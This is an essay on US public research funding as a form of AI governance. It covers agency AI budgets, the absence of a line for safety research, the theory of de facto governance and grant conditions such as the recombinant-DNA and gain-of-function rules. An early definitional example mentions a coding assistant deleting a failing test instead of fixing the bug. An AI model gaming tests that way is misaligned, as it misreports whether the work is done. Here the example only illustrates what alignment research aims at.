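# Public Research Funding as a Form of AI Governance

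## How public money reaches AI research

Public research funding is money that governments give to universities, companies and national laboratories to do research. In the United States, most of the public money for artificial intelligence (AI) research comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university science outside medicine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Energy, and the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War and which includes DARPA, an agency for speculative research. Funding research differs from writing rules for AI companies, but the agencies' choices about what to fund influence which AI techniques exist, how early they arrive, and whether anyone has worked out how to make them safe. Governance by funding means shaping a technology and its risks by choosing which research to pay for, and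 on what terms.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, such as getting a coding assistant to repair a faulty program even when it would be easier to delete the test that exposes the fault. It is one part of safety research, which covers all research meant to reduce harm from AI. Safety research also includes interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), robustness (keeping a model's behavior steady under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and evaluation (for example, testing whether a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus). Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same with fewer resources, such as by developing a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power.

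A funding portfolio is the set of projects a funder supports, viewed as shares of money going to different lines of research. The portfolio in NSF's 2027 request includes $655.2 million for AI, $248.6 million for biotechnology and $231.2 million for quantum information science. AI would receive nearly three times as much as quantum information science.

### The path of a dollar

Federal funding that reaches a university machine learning laboratory through NSF starts with authorization laws, in which Congress sets up programs and names sums that it may later provide. These laws don't require anyone to pay those sums. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The president has asked for about $4.0 billion, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing.

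Congress must appropriate the money. Each year the White House sends Congress a request through its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the appropriations committees of the two chambers then write bills that may follow or ignore it. NSF competes for money with the other agencies in its bill, including the FBI and NASA. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $81.1 billion for all of them together. Congress normally divides NSF's share into six accounts, of which research is by far the largest, and puts more detailed instructions in the reports that accompany the bill. Members of Congress therefore have the most discretion over the total and comparatively little over which projects it funds.

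An agency has considerable discretion over how it divides the money within an account. NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, as Widder (2026) pointed out in *IMHO*, but the division of that money changed. The directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates, including computer science, lost a combined $860 million. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six did, so instructions of this sort evidently constrain the agency only loosely.

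Program staff within a directorate use its share of the budget to create programs. For each program, they publish a solicitation, a call for proposals that explains what is eligible and how the agency will judge it. Researchers then decide what to propose. At NSF, other researchers in the field assess the proposals (peer review), and staff consider these assessments when choosing which to fund. At DARPA, a program manager has far more say in the choice. This official designs the program, picks its teams and can end their funding.

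Selection matters more when the money covers fewer of the good proposals. In 2021, NSF's director told Congress that the agency was funding only half of the proposals worth funding. NSF now estimates that the 2027 budget request would cut its funding rate for competitive awards from 18 percent of proposals to 7 percent. At that rate, reviewers could not choose awards just by rejecting unsound proposals, and whoever ranked the sound ones would have the most power over what gets funded.

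Officials and scientists disagree over who should choose which proposals receive money. An executive order of August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review discretionary awards. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that OMB has since proposed a rule that would go further and let appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose the proposals. Thousands of scientists objected. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the change by arguing that too few grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas, and said that NSF would continue to judge proposals on merit. The rule is blocked for now by a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running when the yearly spending bills are late, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (AIP, 2026). The resolution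 runs only to December 11, 2026, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026).

Officials can also exercise discretion by delaying grants. At a July 2026 hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details. The National Science Board, which approves NSF's major awards and oversees its policy, had no members that month because President Trump had dismissed all 22 in April.

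In the last step, an agency awards the money through a grant, a contract, or an "other transaction." A grant supports research for a public purpose and lets the researcher run it. A contract buys something the government wants for its own use, such as a prototype by a given date. An other transaction is an agreement outside most of the usual rules for grants and contracts, and Congress lets certain agencies, including DARPA, negotiate its terms largely from scratch. The legal form determines how much discretion researchers have, so a professor with a grant can usually pursue a surprising result, which a contractor with a delivery date mostly cannot do.

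### How much there is

The official count of federal AI research spending appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress from the White House body that coordinates science policy. It separates "core" AI, which is research whose main subject is AI, from AI work inside programs that are mainly about something else. NITRD, the interagency program responsible for the count, classifies general methods for machine vision and chips optimized for neural networks as core. It puts research on robots under robotics and most data analysis under data management, and agencies report the AI portion of that work separately.

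| Agency ($ million) | Core AI, 2025 estimate | AI in other fields, 2025 estimate | Core AI, 2026 request | AI in other fields, 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 289 | 976 | 172 | 576 |
| NSF | 549 | 341 | 412 | 105 |
| Energy, including nuclear security | 481 | 165 | 396 | 135 |
| Defense, without DARPA | 430 | 101 | 340 | 54 |
| DARPA | 324 | 0 | 242 | 0 |
| Agriculture | 102 | 9 | 92 | 7 |
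| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 47 | 8 | 48 | 6 |
| All others | 135 | 235 | 133 | 105 |
| Total | 2,357 | 1,834 | 1,834 | 989 |

The columns do not always add up exactly because of rounding, and the two totals of 1,834 match by coincidence. Together the two kinds come to about $4.2 billion for 2025 and $2.8 billion in the 2026 request, a drop of a third.

That fall was only a proposal, and it is a poor guide to what was spent. The request would have cut NSF's funding for all computing research by 57 percent. Congress then cut NSF's whole budget by about 3 percent, from $9.06 billion in 2025 to $8.75 billion in 2026. The Council notes that actual spending tends to exceed requests in fields like this one.

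The figures for AI inside other fields are also somewhat doubtful. NIH accounts for more than half of the 2025 total. In 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request, it classes as AI 40.3 percent of its funding for large-scale data management and 24.3 percent of its funding for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications. Such steady ratios suggest that NIH uses a formula rather than counting projects. DARPA, by contrast, spent $731 million on electronics research in 2025 and reported none of it as AI.

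Depending on how AI spending is counted, official tables can support opposite claims about whether the administration is protecting AI research at NSF or gutting it. On its web page *Super Intelligence*, NSF puts its AI investment at over $700 million each year. (Under an executive order of September 2026, NSF is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications.) In NSF's budget table for its 2026 request, AI funding rises by 3 percent, from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million. In the Council's count of NSF's AI funding for the same two years, it falls by 37 percent, from $825 million to $517 million.

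For 2027, the president has requested $3.96 billion for NSF, 55 percent less than Congress enacted for 2026. The request includes $655.2 million for AI. Taking NSF's earlier figure of "over $700 million" at face value, AI's share of the agency's budget would rise from roughly 8 percent to about 17 percent without any increase in AI funding. Congress seems unlikely to approve that total. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported in November that House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut and Senate appropriators a modest increase.

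The same tilt appears across the government. In July 2026 Kratsios told Congress that federal research funding overall was set to decline in 2027, and on the same day the administration pledged more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science. The White House's announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), does not break the total down by agency or year. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists some amounts that officials gave at the launch: over $250 million from the Department of Energy, over $200 million from Defense in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, and over $100 million from NASA across several years. These amounts total about $1.9 billion, and the largest depends on 2027 spending bills that Congress had not yet passed. Adding the $5 billion to the yearly totals above could count some of the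 same money twice.

### Beside the companies

Frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models, spend much larger sums. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of that went to research and development, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese financial newswire report that cited audited accounts confirmed by people with knowledge of them. If that is right, OpenAI's research spending was more than four times the federal AI total for 2025 and about twice NSF's entire budget.

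Anthropic disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. From the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. NSF would take about ninety years to spend that much at its 2026 budget, though this gives only a sense of proportion because the commitments are not a single year's spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion from the same filing. That figure is even less useful for comparison, because Mowshowitz traces the loss to a revaluation of investors' notes as the company's shares rose, which is not research spending.

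The two sides also spend on different things. Much of a company's research budget goes on the computing power and staff to build its next model. The federal total includes a great deal of medical data analysis that has no bearing on such models, so the gap in research on general AI is probably wider than in the raw figures. A government this far behind cannot set the pace of frontier AI research through the amount it spends, but it can pay for work that companies neglect. The Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

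### The missing line for safety

The official figures cannot show whether safety research is part of that complement. The Council's tables sort research by technical field and by agency, with no row or column for safety, and they do not separate work meant to make AI safer from work meant to make it more capable. The text does mention safety topics. Under "security and resilience" the Council lists the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, next to defense against AI-driven cyberattacks. Robustness appears under next-generation AI, in the same phrase as efficiency, and evaluation appears under standards, where one stated purpose is to get AI widely adopted. None of these headings has a dollar figure, so a reader of the supplement could not tell whether agencies had doubled their interpretability research or dropped it. IARPA, the research arm of the intelligence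 agencies, takes part in the program but has no row in the tables.

The newer documents do not list AI safety as a separate category either. The table of contents of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI as a "Frontier Initiative" but has no heading for AI safety. The White House named eighteen challenges for the Genesis Mission, from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components. One is to develop better chips for AI, but none is about making AI itself safer.

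The item closest to safety funding in the 2027 request is $27 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. That sum includes $5 million for an effort both to publish evaluations of frontier models and to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

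## When a funding choice counts as governance

The federal tables have no row for AI safety, and no official announced a decision to leave it out. Whether that gap is a policy depends on when research funding counts as governance. It counts only if it meets three conditions. First, the funder could have spent the same money on another line of research. Second, the choice shapes a technology and its risks in ways that a competent official could have foreseen, even if nobody intended them. Third, the funder is pursuing a public goal. A company's choice of research projects may change people's risks far more than any agency's does, but it isn't governance because the company is pursuing its own ends.

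Research funding overlaps with other tools that governments have. Suppose a government worries that AI models will help novices grow dangerous viruses. It could regulate by requiring companies to test their models before release and fining those that refuse. It could publish a voluntary standard, which describes a good test that companies are free to ignore. It could refuse to buy any model that fails a test. It could use industrial policy, which supports the growth of an industry, to subsidize companies that sell such tests. Governance by funding would mean paying researchers to work out how to test a model for this danger in the first place. Regulators and buyers can't use such a test until somebody has done that work.

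Unlike a regulation, a funding solicitation binds only the people who take the money. Research funding is harder to separate from purchasing and industrial policy. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized money for NSF's research and also subsidized chip factories, and a DARPA contract for a prototype is partly a purchase. In such cases, the definition covers only the part that pays for new knowledge or methods.

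The idea that governments can govern a technology while researchers are still inventing it has some official backing. In a chapter for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer (2018) urged governments to rely less on regulating technologies after the fact and to engage with the innovation process itself. They recommended, among other instruments, public participation in setting research agendas.

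### The argument in five premises

The case for treating research funding as AI governance has five premises, and any of them could turn out to be false.

1. Funders choose among lines of research and could choose otherwise. This would fail if the law or the supply of good proposals settled the matter, so that different officials with the same budget would have funded the same work.
2. The choice changes what researchers study. This would fail if researchers mostly relabelled their plans, describing work they already intended to do in the funder's preferred terms. It would also fail if additionality were close to zero, meaning that someone else would have paid for nearly all the same research.
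3. What researchers study changes the risks people later bear. Evidence that publicly funded results seldom reach the AI systems people use would defeat this premise. So would evidence that nobody can tell in advance whether a line of research raises risk or lowers it.
4. Shaping such risks on the public's behalf is governance. This would fail if governing required the power to command, or if the premise stretched the word so far that it excluded nothing.
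5. Officials do not make, explain or review these choices as governance. This would fail if agencies already set out how their portfolios should affect risk, compared alternatives and answered to someone for the result.

The first four premises are enough to show that research funding governs AI. The fifth gives a reason to object, because it implies that officials exercise this power without the checks that usually come with it. If the fifth is false, research funding still governs AI, but there is much less to object to.

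The first premise is the safest. NSF's research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026, yet officials moved hundreds of millions of dollars within it. The second premise is less certain. In *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed the research on how science policy affects the content of science and concluded that little is yet known, although they regard funding as the main channel of influence.

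### Governing without commands

NSF doesn't forbid anything, so anyone who thinks governing means giving orders will reject premise 4. Scholars of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, faced the same difficulty in the 2000s. Regulators in Europe and the United States were still reviewing existing rules and considering voluntary reporting as a stopgap, so by that narrow definition hardly anyone was governing the field.

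Rip (2010), in *De facto Governance of Nanotechnologies*, argued that a great deal of nanotechnology governance was already happening. Companies and research bodies were adopting voluntary codes of conduct, officials were calling for "responsible development", and public debate was settling which risks deserved attention. Together these activities set expectations for researchers, although no single actor was responsible for the whole arrangement. Rip called this de facto governance. He and Matthew Kearnes also wrote about nanotechnology's "emerging governance landscape" for a volume whose German title means *Beyond Regulation*.

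Gupta and Möller (2018), in *De facto governance*, applied the idea to climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter warming. They argued that "unacknowledged sources of steering", particularly high-level expert assessments, were already ordering the field, which other scholars had described as largely ungoverned because it lacked formal rules. If a report can govern a field of research by describing it, there is at least as strong a case that an agency governs the field by deciding which parts to fund.

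In Rip's account nobody is in charge, whereas an agency's solicitation comes from a particular office on a particular date, and a member of Congress can call that office's director to a hearing. The national AI portfolio, however, is de facto governance in Rip's sense, because nobody sets it. NIH, NSF, the Department of Energy and DARPA each make their own plans, and the interagency program mainly adds up the figures.

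Scholars of climate policy who study networks of cities, companies and charities use a more formal test. As Horton and Koromenos (2024) report it, governance pursues public goals, steers a particular group of actors, and has authority in the eyes of those involved. It doesn't require a power to punish. NSF pursues goals that Congress gave it and tries to steer researchers, who accept its right to decide even when they dislike the decision. The dispute over whether political appointees may overrule peer reviewers is about authority, and it would be hard to explain if NSF only handed out money.

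### Governing by omission

Funders can also shape risks through the research they don't fund. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) examined research that social movements or other civil society groups consider worthwhile but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. David Hess, a co-author, had earlier studied how such gaps leave campaigners without the knowledge they need to challenge a powerful industry or government.

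Their chlorine example shows how this happens. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the United States and Canada, wanted industry to give up most major uses of chlorine. They argued that governments should presume the whole class of chlorinated chemicals to be dangerous. Regulators in both countries instead restricted individual chemicals after research had shown that each one was harmful.

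Jeff Howard conducted 27 interviews about the dispute. Supporters of the phase-out told regulators that the existing approach depended on research nobody could complete, because industry was producing tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated substances, by-products and breakdown products. A century of investment in chlorine chemistry had also pulled industrial research away from alternatives. Regulators who wanted to act therefore lacked both evidence against most of the substances and substitutes that would have made a ban affordable. This situation resulted from decades of research choices, many of them made by companies, rather than from any rule.

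Every funding portfolio omits almost all possible research, so an omission alone does not count as governance. It can count only if someone had identified the missing research and the funder could have paid for it. Even then, people may disagree about whether the work is worth doing. Frickel and colleagues accept that scientists may think a topic is better left alone even when a social movement considers it neglected. They also leave open how far their findings apply outside health and environmental science, the subject of three of their four cases.

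### Why early choices matter most

The chlorine campaigners arrived when the industry was already a century old. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", according to a passage from his book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, attributes the later difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power give it an interest of this kind.

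Research funders make their choices while a technology is still easy to control. If an agency drops a technique before anyone has built products on it, a few laboratories suffer and hardly anyone else notices. But the agency also knows very little at that stage, so it may drop the wrong technique. Collingridge advised people in this position to keep several options open and to prefer decisions they could later correct. He favored systems with many small units over systems with a few large ones that depend on specialized, expensive infrastructure. For an AI funder, this suggests supporting rival techniques in modest amounts, even when one of them looks like the winner. A funder can also learn about a technology's harms sooner by paying for research on them early, as it does when it funds evaluation.

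Public money can still influence AI techniques that companies have not yet committed to, such as a training method or a way of inspecting models that exists only in a few academic papers. Companies have already committed too much to today's large models for an agency to redirect them with grants.

### Polanyi against Bernal

Collingridge's advice assumes that people can steer research at least a little. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought they could not. He was answering a British movement for planned science, whose best-known member was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal argued that profit and preparation for war already steered research, and that society should plan it to meet human needs instead. Like many others, he took encouragement from Soviet planning. In January 1943 the Association of Scientific Workers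 filled a large London hall for a meeting that, according to its official summary, decided that scientists would no longer conduct research as an end in itself.

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers will finish the puzzle fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that each can see when someone else's move makes it possible to place a new piece. If a director told them all what to do, the group would be only as effective as one person. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results, and Polanyi believed that central direction would bring their progress almost to a standstill.

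Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee what research will lead to. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio program about technical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity, then forty years old, and could not think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

In that sentence, Polanyi concedes that governments can kill a line of research, as he says the Soviet Union did with genetics for twenty-five years. This means they can govern by omission. He also wanted funders to move money out of exhausted fields and into "the growing points of science", which is a rule for setting a portfolio, although its only goal is scientific merit. And he explicitly set aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories, where the atomic bomb was developed.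 Einstein could not have predicted the bomb in 1905, but the officials who funded the Manhattan Project knew they were trying to build one. Much AI research similarly aims at a stated improvement within a few years.

Polanyi is more persuasive about detailed planning of basic science. He recalled how the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, tried in 1945 and 1946 to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. He found the committees' lists vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have ignored them. But this was a single exercise, and the Royal Society was only making recommendations. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes seriously Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science but would moderate his main conclusions. That seems fair, since money was already steering research, as Bernal saw, even though Polanyi was right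 that a planner could badly misjudge where it would lead.

### A lottery, a rich foundation and a surprise

A funder that picks winners by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for some grants, still governs research by deciding who may enter and how much money to give away. A lottery open only to proposals on interpretability, for example, would firmly steer AI research toward that topic. Only a lottery open to every field would come close to falling outside the definition, because the mix of applications would then determine the mix of awards.

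Ordinary peer review may also involve considerable luck. Gläser and Laudel report that the first study of peer review at NSF, published in 1981, found that an applicant's chance of approval was no different than under random selection. They also cite later studies in which reviewers identified exceptional research under suitable conditions. To the extent that the 1981 result holds, NSF steers research much more through its solicitations than through its panels' rankings of proposals.

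A private foundation that spent more on alignment research than the state did would raise a different difficulty, because it could govern without answering to voters. Polanyi thought public and private money served the advance of science equally well, provided that scientific opinion guided its distribution. The climate scholars' test also allows private bodies to govern. A foundation meets it by pursuing a public goal, steering researchers and having enough standing in the field for them to treat its priorities as authoritative. But it acts on the public's behalf only in the weak sense that it means to serve the public, because voters cannot replace its trustees and no legislature approves its budget. Voters can still hold a government to account for leaving a whole line of research to such a foundation, since that is also a funding choice.

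No one in 1905 could have traced a path from Einstein's paper on relativity to a weapon, so it would be absurd to say that his supporters were governing nuclear risk. But a funder should not be excused from every effect it failed to predict in detail. Genus and Stirling argue that people can be accountable for the general direction they favor, even when they could not reasonably have foreseen the particular harms. An agency that funds cheaper ways to train AI models can know that more people will be able to train capable models, even though it cannot know who will use these methods, and that is enough for its choice to count as governance.

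### Does this make every budget governance?

A state's highway spending affects how many people die in crashes, and its school budget may affect crime. A skeptic could say that if shaping risks on the public's behalf is governance, then every budget line is governance and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

This is partly right. Officials who decide where highways go are governing, and American law more or less treats them that way. Before they build a major road with federal money, they normally have to study its environmental effects, compare alternatives and hear from the public. Calling a budget decision governance is therefore useful because it leads people to ask whether anyone reviews the decision's risks.

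The definition also excludes a lot of spending. A new roof for NSF's headquarters doesn't count because it favors no line of research over another. A grant for editing medieval manuscripts favors one line of research, but it has no foreseeable effect on the risks of any technology, so it doesn't count either. NSF's spending on quantum information science counts because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption people now rely on. One can test each case by asking whether moving the money to a specific alternative would foreseeably change the dangers other people face.

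Whether a funding choice counts as governance is often a matter of degree. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars will rarely change anyone's risks by itself, so it makes more sense to apply the definition to solicitations and whole portfolios. Some readers may prefer to call the weaker cases "influence", and the argument would still hold because it depends only on the strong ones.

### How officials review a regulation and a solicitation

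The easiest way to test Premise 5 is to compare what a US agency must do before issuing a regulation with what it must do before issuing a call for research proposals.

| | Regulation | Solicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | The agency normally publishes a draft and takes comments from anyone | The agency can publish the finished call without taking comments |
| Reasons | The agency must explain the rule and respond to significant comments | The agency states its goals and criteria but need not explain which topics it passed over |
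| Costs and alternatives | For rules with large economic effects, agencies generally send the White House an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives | No general requirement for such an analysis |
| Courts | Judges can strike down a rule that they find arbitrary | Judges seldom review how an agency divides a lump sum from Congress |

Much of the difference comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which generally requires agencies to take public comments on proposed rules but exempts matters relating to grants and contracts. The Supreme Court widened the difference in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), when it held that courts generally cannot review how an agency allocates a lump-sum appropriation. An agency could therefore start a $100 million program to make AI models more capable without asking for public comment. Thousands of scientists were able to object to OMB's plan for choosing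 grants because OMB had proposed it as a rule.

Solicitations do get some review. Agency staff and lawyers clear them, congressional committees can ask about them, and peer reviewers judge the proposals that arrive. Under the executive order of August 2025, political appointees also review new funding announcements as well as awards. This review by appointees counts somewhat against premise 5, since it treats the choice of research as a policy decision that an elected government should answer for. But the appointees' task is to check whether funding fits the administration's priorities, and no one involved in any of these reviews has a general duty to ask how a program would change the risks from AI.

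*The past and future of RRI* (Rip, 2014) attributes this to governments' traditional practice of having some ministries promote technology and others control it. Research funders belong on the promoting side, where officials can come to regard caution as somebody else's job, or even as a mistake. In 2004 Philip Bond, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, said that trying to halt progress in nanotechnology would be unethical, given its potential. Rip observes that the gap between promotion and control has since narrowed a little.

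Premise 5, taken literally, is false in Europe, where funders have gone further in accepting responsibility for the direction of research. The European Commission adopted a code of conduct for nanotechnology research in 2008, and later made "responsible research and innovation" a theme of its main research program. This means considering the possible effects of research early, with the public involved, and adjusting the work in response.

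Smith, Schäfer and Bernstein (2023), in *Governing beyond the project*, interviewed 47 people who had worked on responsible innovation and observed funding agencies at work between 2018 and 2021. They found that funders had mostly passed the responsibility down to individual projects, typically by paying social scientists to work alongside engineers and natural scientists. The funders' own agendas and calls for proposals changed little. Because teams need preliminary results to win a grant, they had often made the main scientific decisions before the social scientists arrived. Some European administrators simply relabelled the application form's section on ethics and social implications as responsible innovation.

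Only two of the 47 interviewees worked in the United States, so the study is much better evidence about Europe. Its general judgment is that funders "usually work quietly and out of public sight". A University of Edinburgh group that studies research funders also describes them as "frequently-overlooked", but Smith belongs to the group, so its opinion is hardly independent. The evidence supports a narrower version of premise 5, in which officials sometimes describe funding as a way of governing technology but seldom review their choice between lines of research as a governance decision.

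Putting every solicitation through the full process for making regulations would add months to programs that are often already slow, and the organizations with the most at stake would probably submit the most comments. Smith and colleagues would rather have funders experiment with how they set agendas, write calls and evaluate results. British research councils have already asked members of the public to help set priorities in nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Researchers studying health and food security have compared the research that funders support with the needs it is supposed to meet. Smith and colleagues admit that it is less clear how an agency would turn such a comparison into funding decisions.

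## Conditions, pauses and bans attached to research money

Officials are open about governing technology when they attach conditions to a grant. These conditions are terms that researchers accept along with the money, and they change how researchers may do the work. Officials seldom describe dividing money among areas of research as governing, although it changes how much of each gets done. A funding ban is a public decision to give one area no money. In 2001, for example, President George W. Bush limited federal money for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines, though privately funded laboratories could still create new ones.

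Biology has the longest record here, because US agencies have attached safety conditions to its grants for fifty years.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was about to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in monkeys, into a bacterium. Nobody knew whether the bacterium could give people cancer if it escaped, and another scientist persuaded Berg to wait. Others continued experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A committee chaired by Berg then asked scientists to suspend the riskiest experiments and asked NIH to draw up guidelines. In early 1975, more than 100 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume work under safety rules. According to *The Republic of Science Grants*, a draft article by Fordham University law professor Bloomfield, NIH's advisory committee adopted their recommendations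 the day after the meeting ended, and NIH issued full guidelines sixteen months later.

The 1976 guidelines barred a few especially dangerous experiments and, among the rest, required stricter containment for riskier ones. Scientists classified their own experiments, and a committee at each institution checked that its laboratories met the requirements. NIH promised site visits only for laboratories meant to hold "extremely hazardous" organisms.

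At first, the guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money. Today they cover all research of this kind at an institution that receives NIH funding for any of it, even when a company or charity pays for the project. An institution that breaks them can lose that funding or have to seek NIH's approval before each new experiment. A company with no NIH money could legally ignore them, but private firms sought NIH's approval for their experiments anyway. Some local governments also wrote the guidelines into law, making them binding on companies.

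NIH later relaxed many of the requirements. Its director also rallied scientists against bills in Congress that would have regulated genetic engineering, so the grant conditions partly took the place of a law. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all laboratory research with microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified or not, at any institution that receives NIH funding. NIH held six regional listening sessions beforehand and took comments until October 19, which is far more consultation than a typical solicitation gets.

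### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Virologists use them to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics fear that an altered virus could escape. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some of this work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them resume. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent agency, ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case.

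A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for new rules. The White House issued those rules in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Measure | Research covered | Consequences for funded researchers | Privately funded research |
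|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | No new federal money, and a request to stop existing projects voluntarily | Could continue, though officials asked for a voluntary pause |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to create enhanced versions of likely pandemic pathogens | A review before funding, which could end in refusal or extra conditions | Could continue |
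| 2025 order | Work that could make any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways | Suspension of funding, and up to five years without federal life-science grants for violations | Could continue while officials drew up a plan for it |
| 2026 policy | Much the same seven outcomes, in any biological agent | A permanent funding ban, with penalties like those in the order and possible liability for fraud | Can continue, but institutions with federal life-science money must look for it and report it yearly |

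The 2026 policy bans funding for research with a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. An agency may still fund research that merely could produce such an outcome, once an independent review body confirms that it falls outside the ban. Researchers have to decide which description fits before they apply. Baer (2026) observes in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* that the distinction will often depend on scientific judgment. The grant condition also has some of the force of an ordinary law because, as Baer warns, a wrong certification could expose an institution to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from people who obtain its money by fraud.

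A laboratory with no federal money faces much less pressure. The policy "strongly encouraged" it to adopt equivalent oversight and warned that refusing might affect its future eligibility for federal money. A footnote in the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require a statute.

The policy may considerably hinder permitted research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The suspensions last until agencies publish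 guidance and set up the new reviews. One passage of the policy allows 120 days for the guidance and another allows 180, so the deadline is either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027.

Vague conditions with severe penalties probably lead researchers to drop more projects than officials reject. Bloomfield cites a RAND survey of NIH grantees about a milder condition, the ethics review of research on people. Almost one in five had abandoned or decided against a project because of the prospect of review, though the figure doesn't show how many of those projects deserved to go ahead.

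Agencies can also ban an activity within a single program. In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this restriction conflicted with the program's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

### How often grants carry AI terms

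The Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. Local officials used some of them to track tenants with facial recognition and to gather evidence for evictions. When members of Congress complained, the department replied that nobody had broken a rule, because the grant's terms did not mention such uses. It banned automated surveillance in later grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) opens with this case because agencies can rarely add terms once a grant has begun.

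Federal agencies call a solicitation a notice of funding opportunity, or NOFO. Bateyko and Levy gathered the full text of 40,514 NOFOs for the years 2009 to 2024 from Grants.gov, the government's central listing. They left out defense and intelligence agencies and searched for thirteen terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", that OMB had used in its guidance on AI. The search found 633 notices, which they read by hand, keeping the 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it.

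| What the notice did | Number of notices |
|---|---|
| Funded AI research | 124 |
| Suggested AI as a tool for some other goal | 109 |
| Funded education or training in AI | 108 |
| Funded the creation or use of an AI tool | 60 |
| Promoted AI-related business partnerships | 6 |

Only nine of the 407 grant notices set criteria or conditions specific to AI. For instance, the Library of Congress barred recipients from making teaching materials with generative AI, and the Environmental Protection Agency excluded "black box concepts" such as machine learning from a program on water pollution. In 2018 the National Institute of Justice asked for prototypes of tools to combat human trafficking so that third parties could audit them. None of the conditions Bateyko and Levy describe required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

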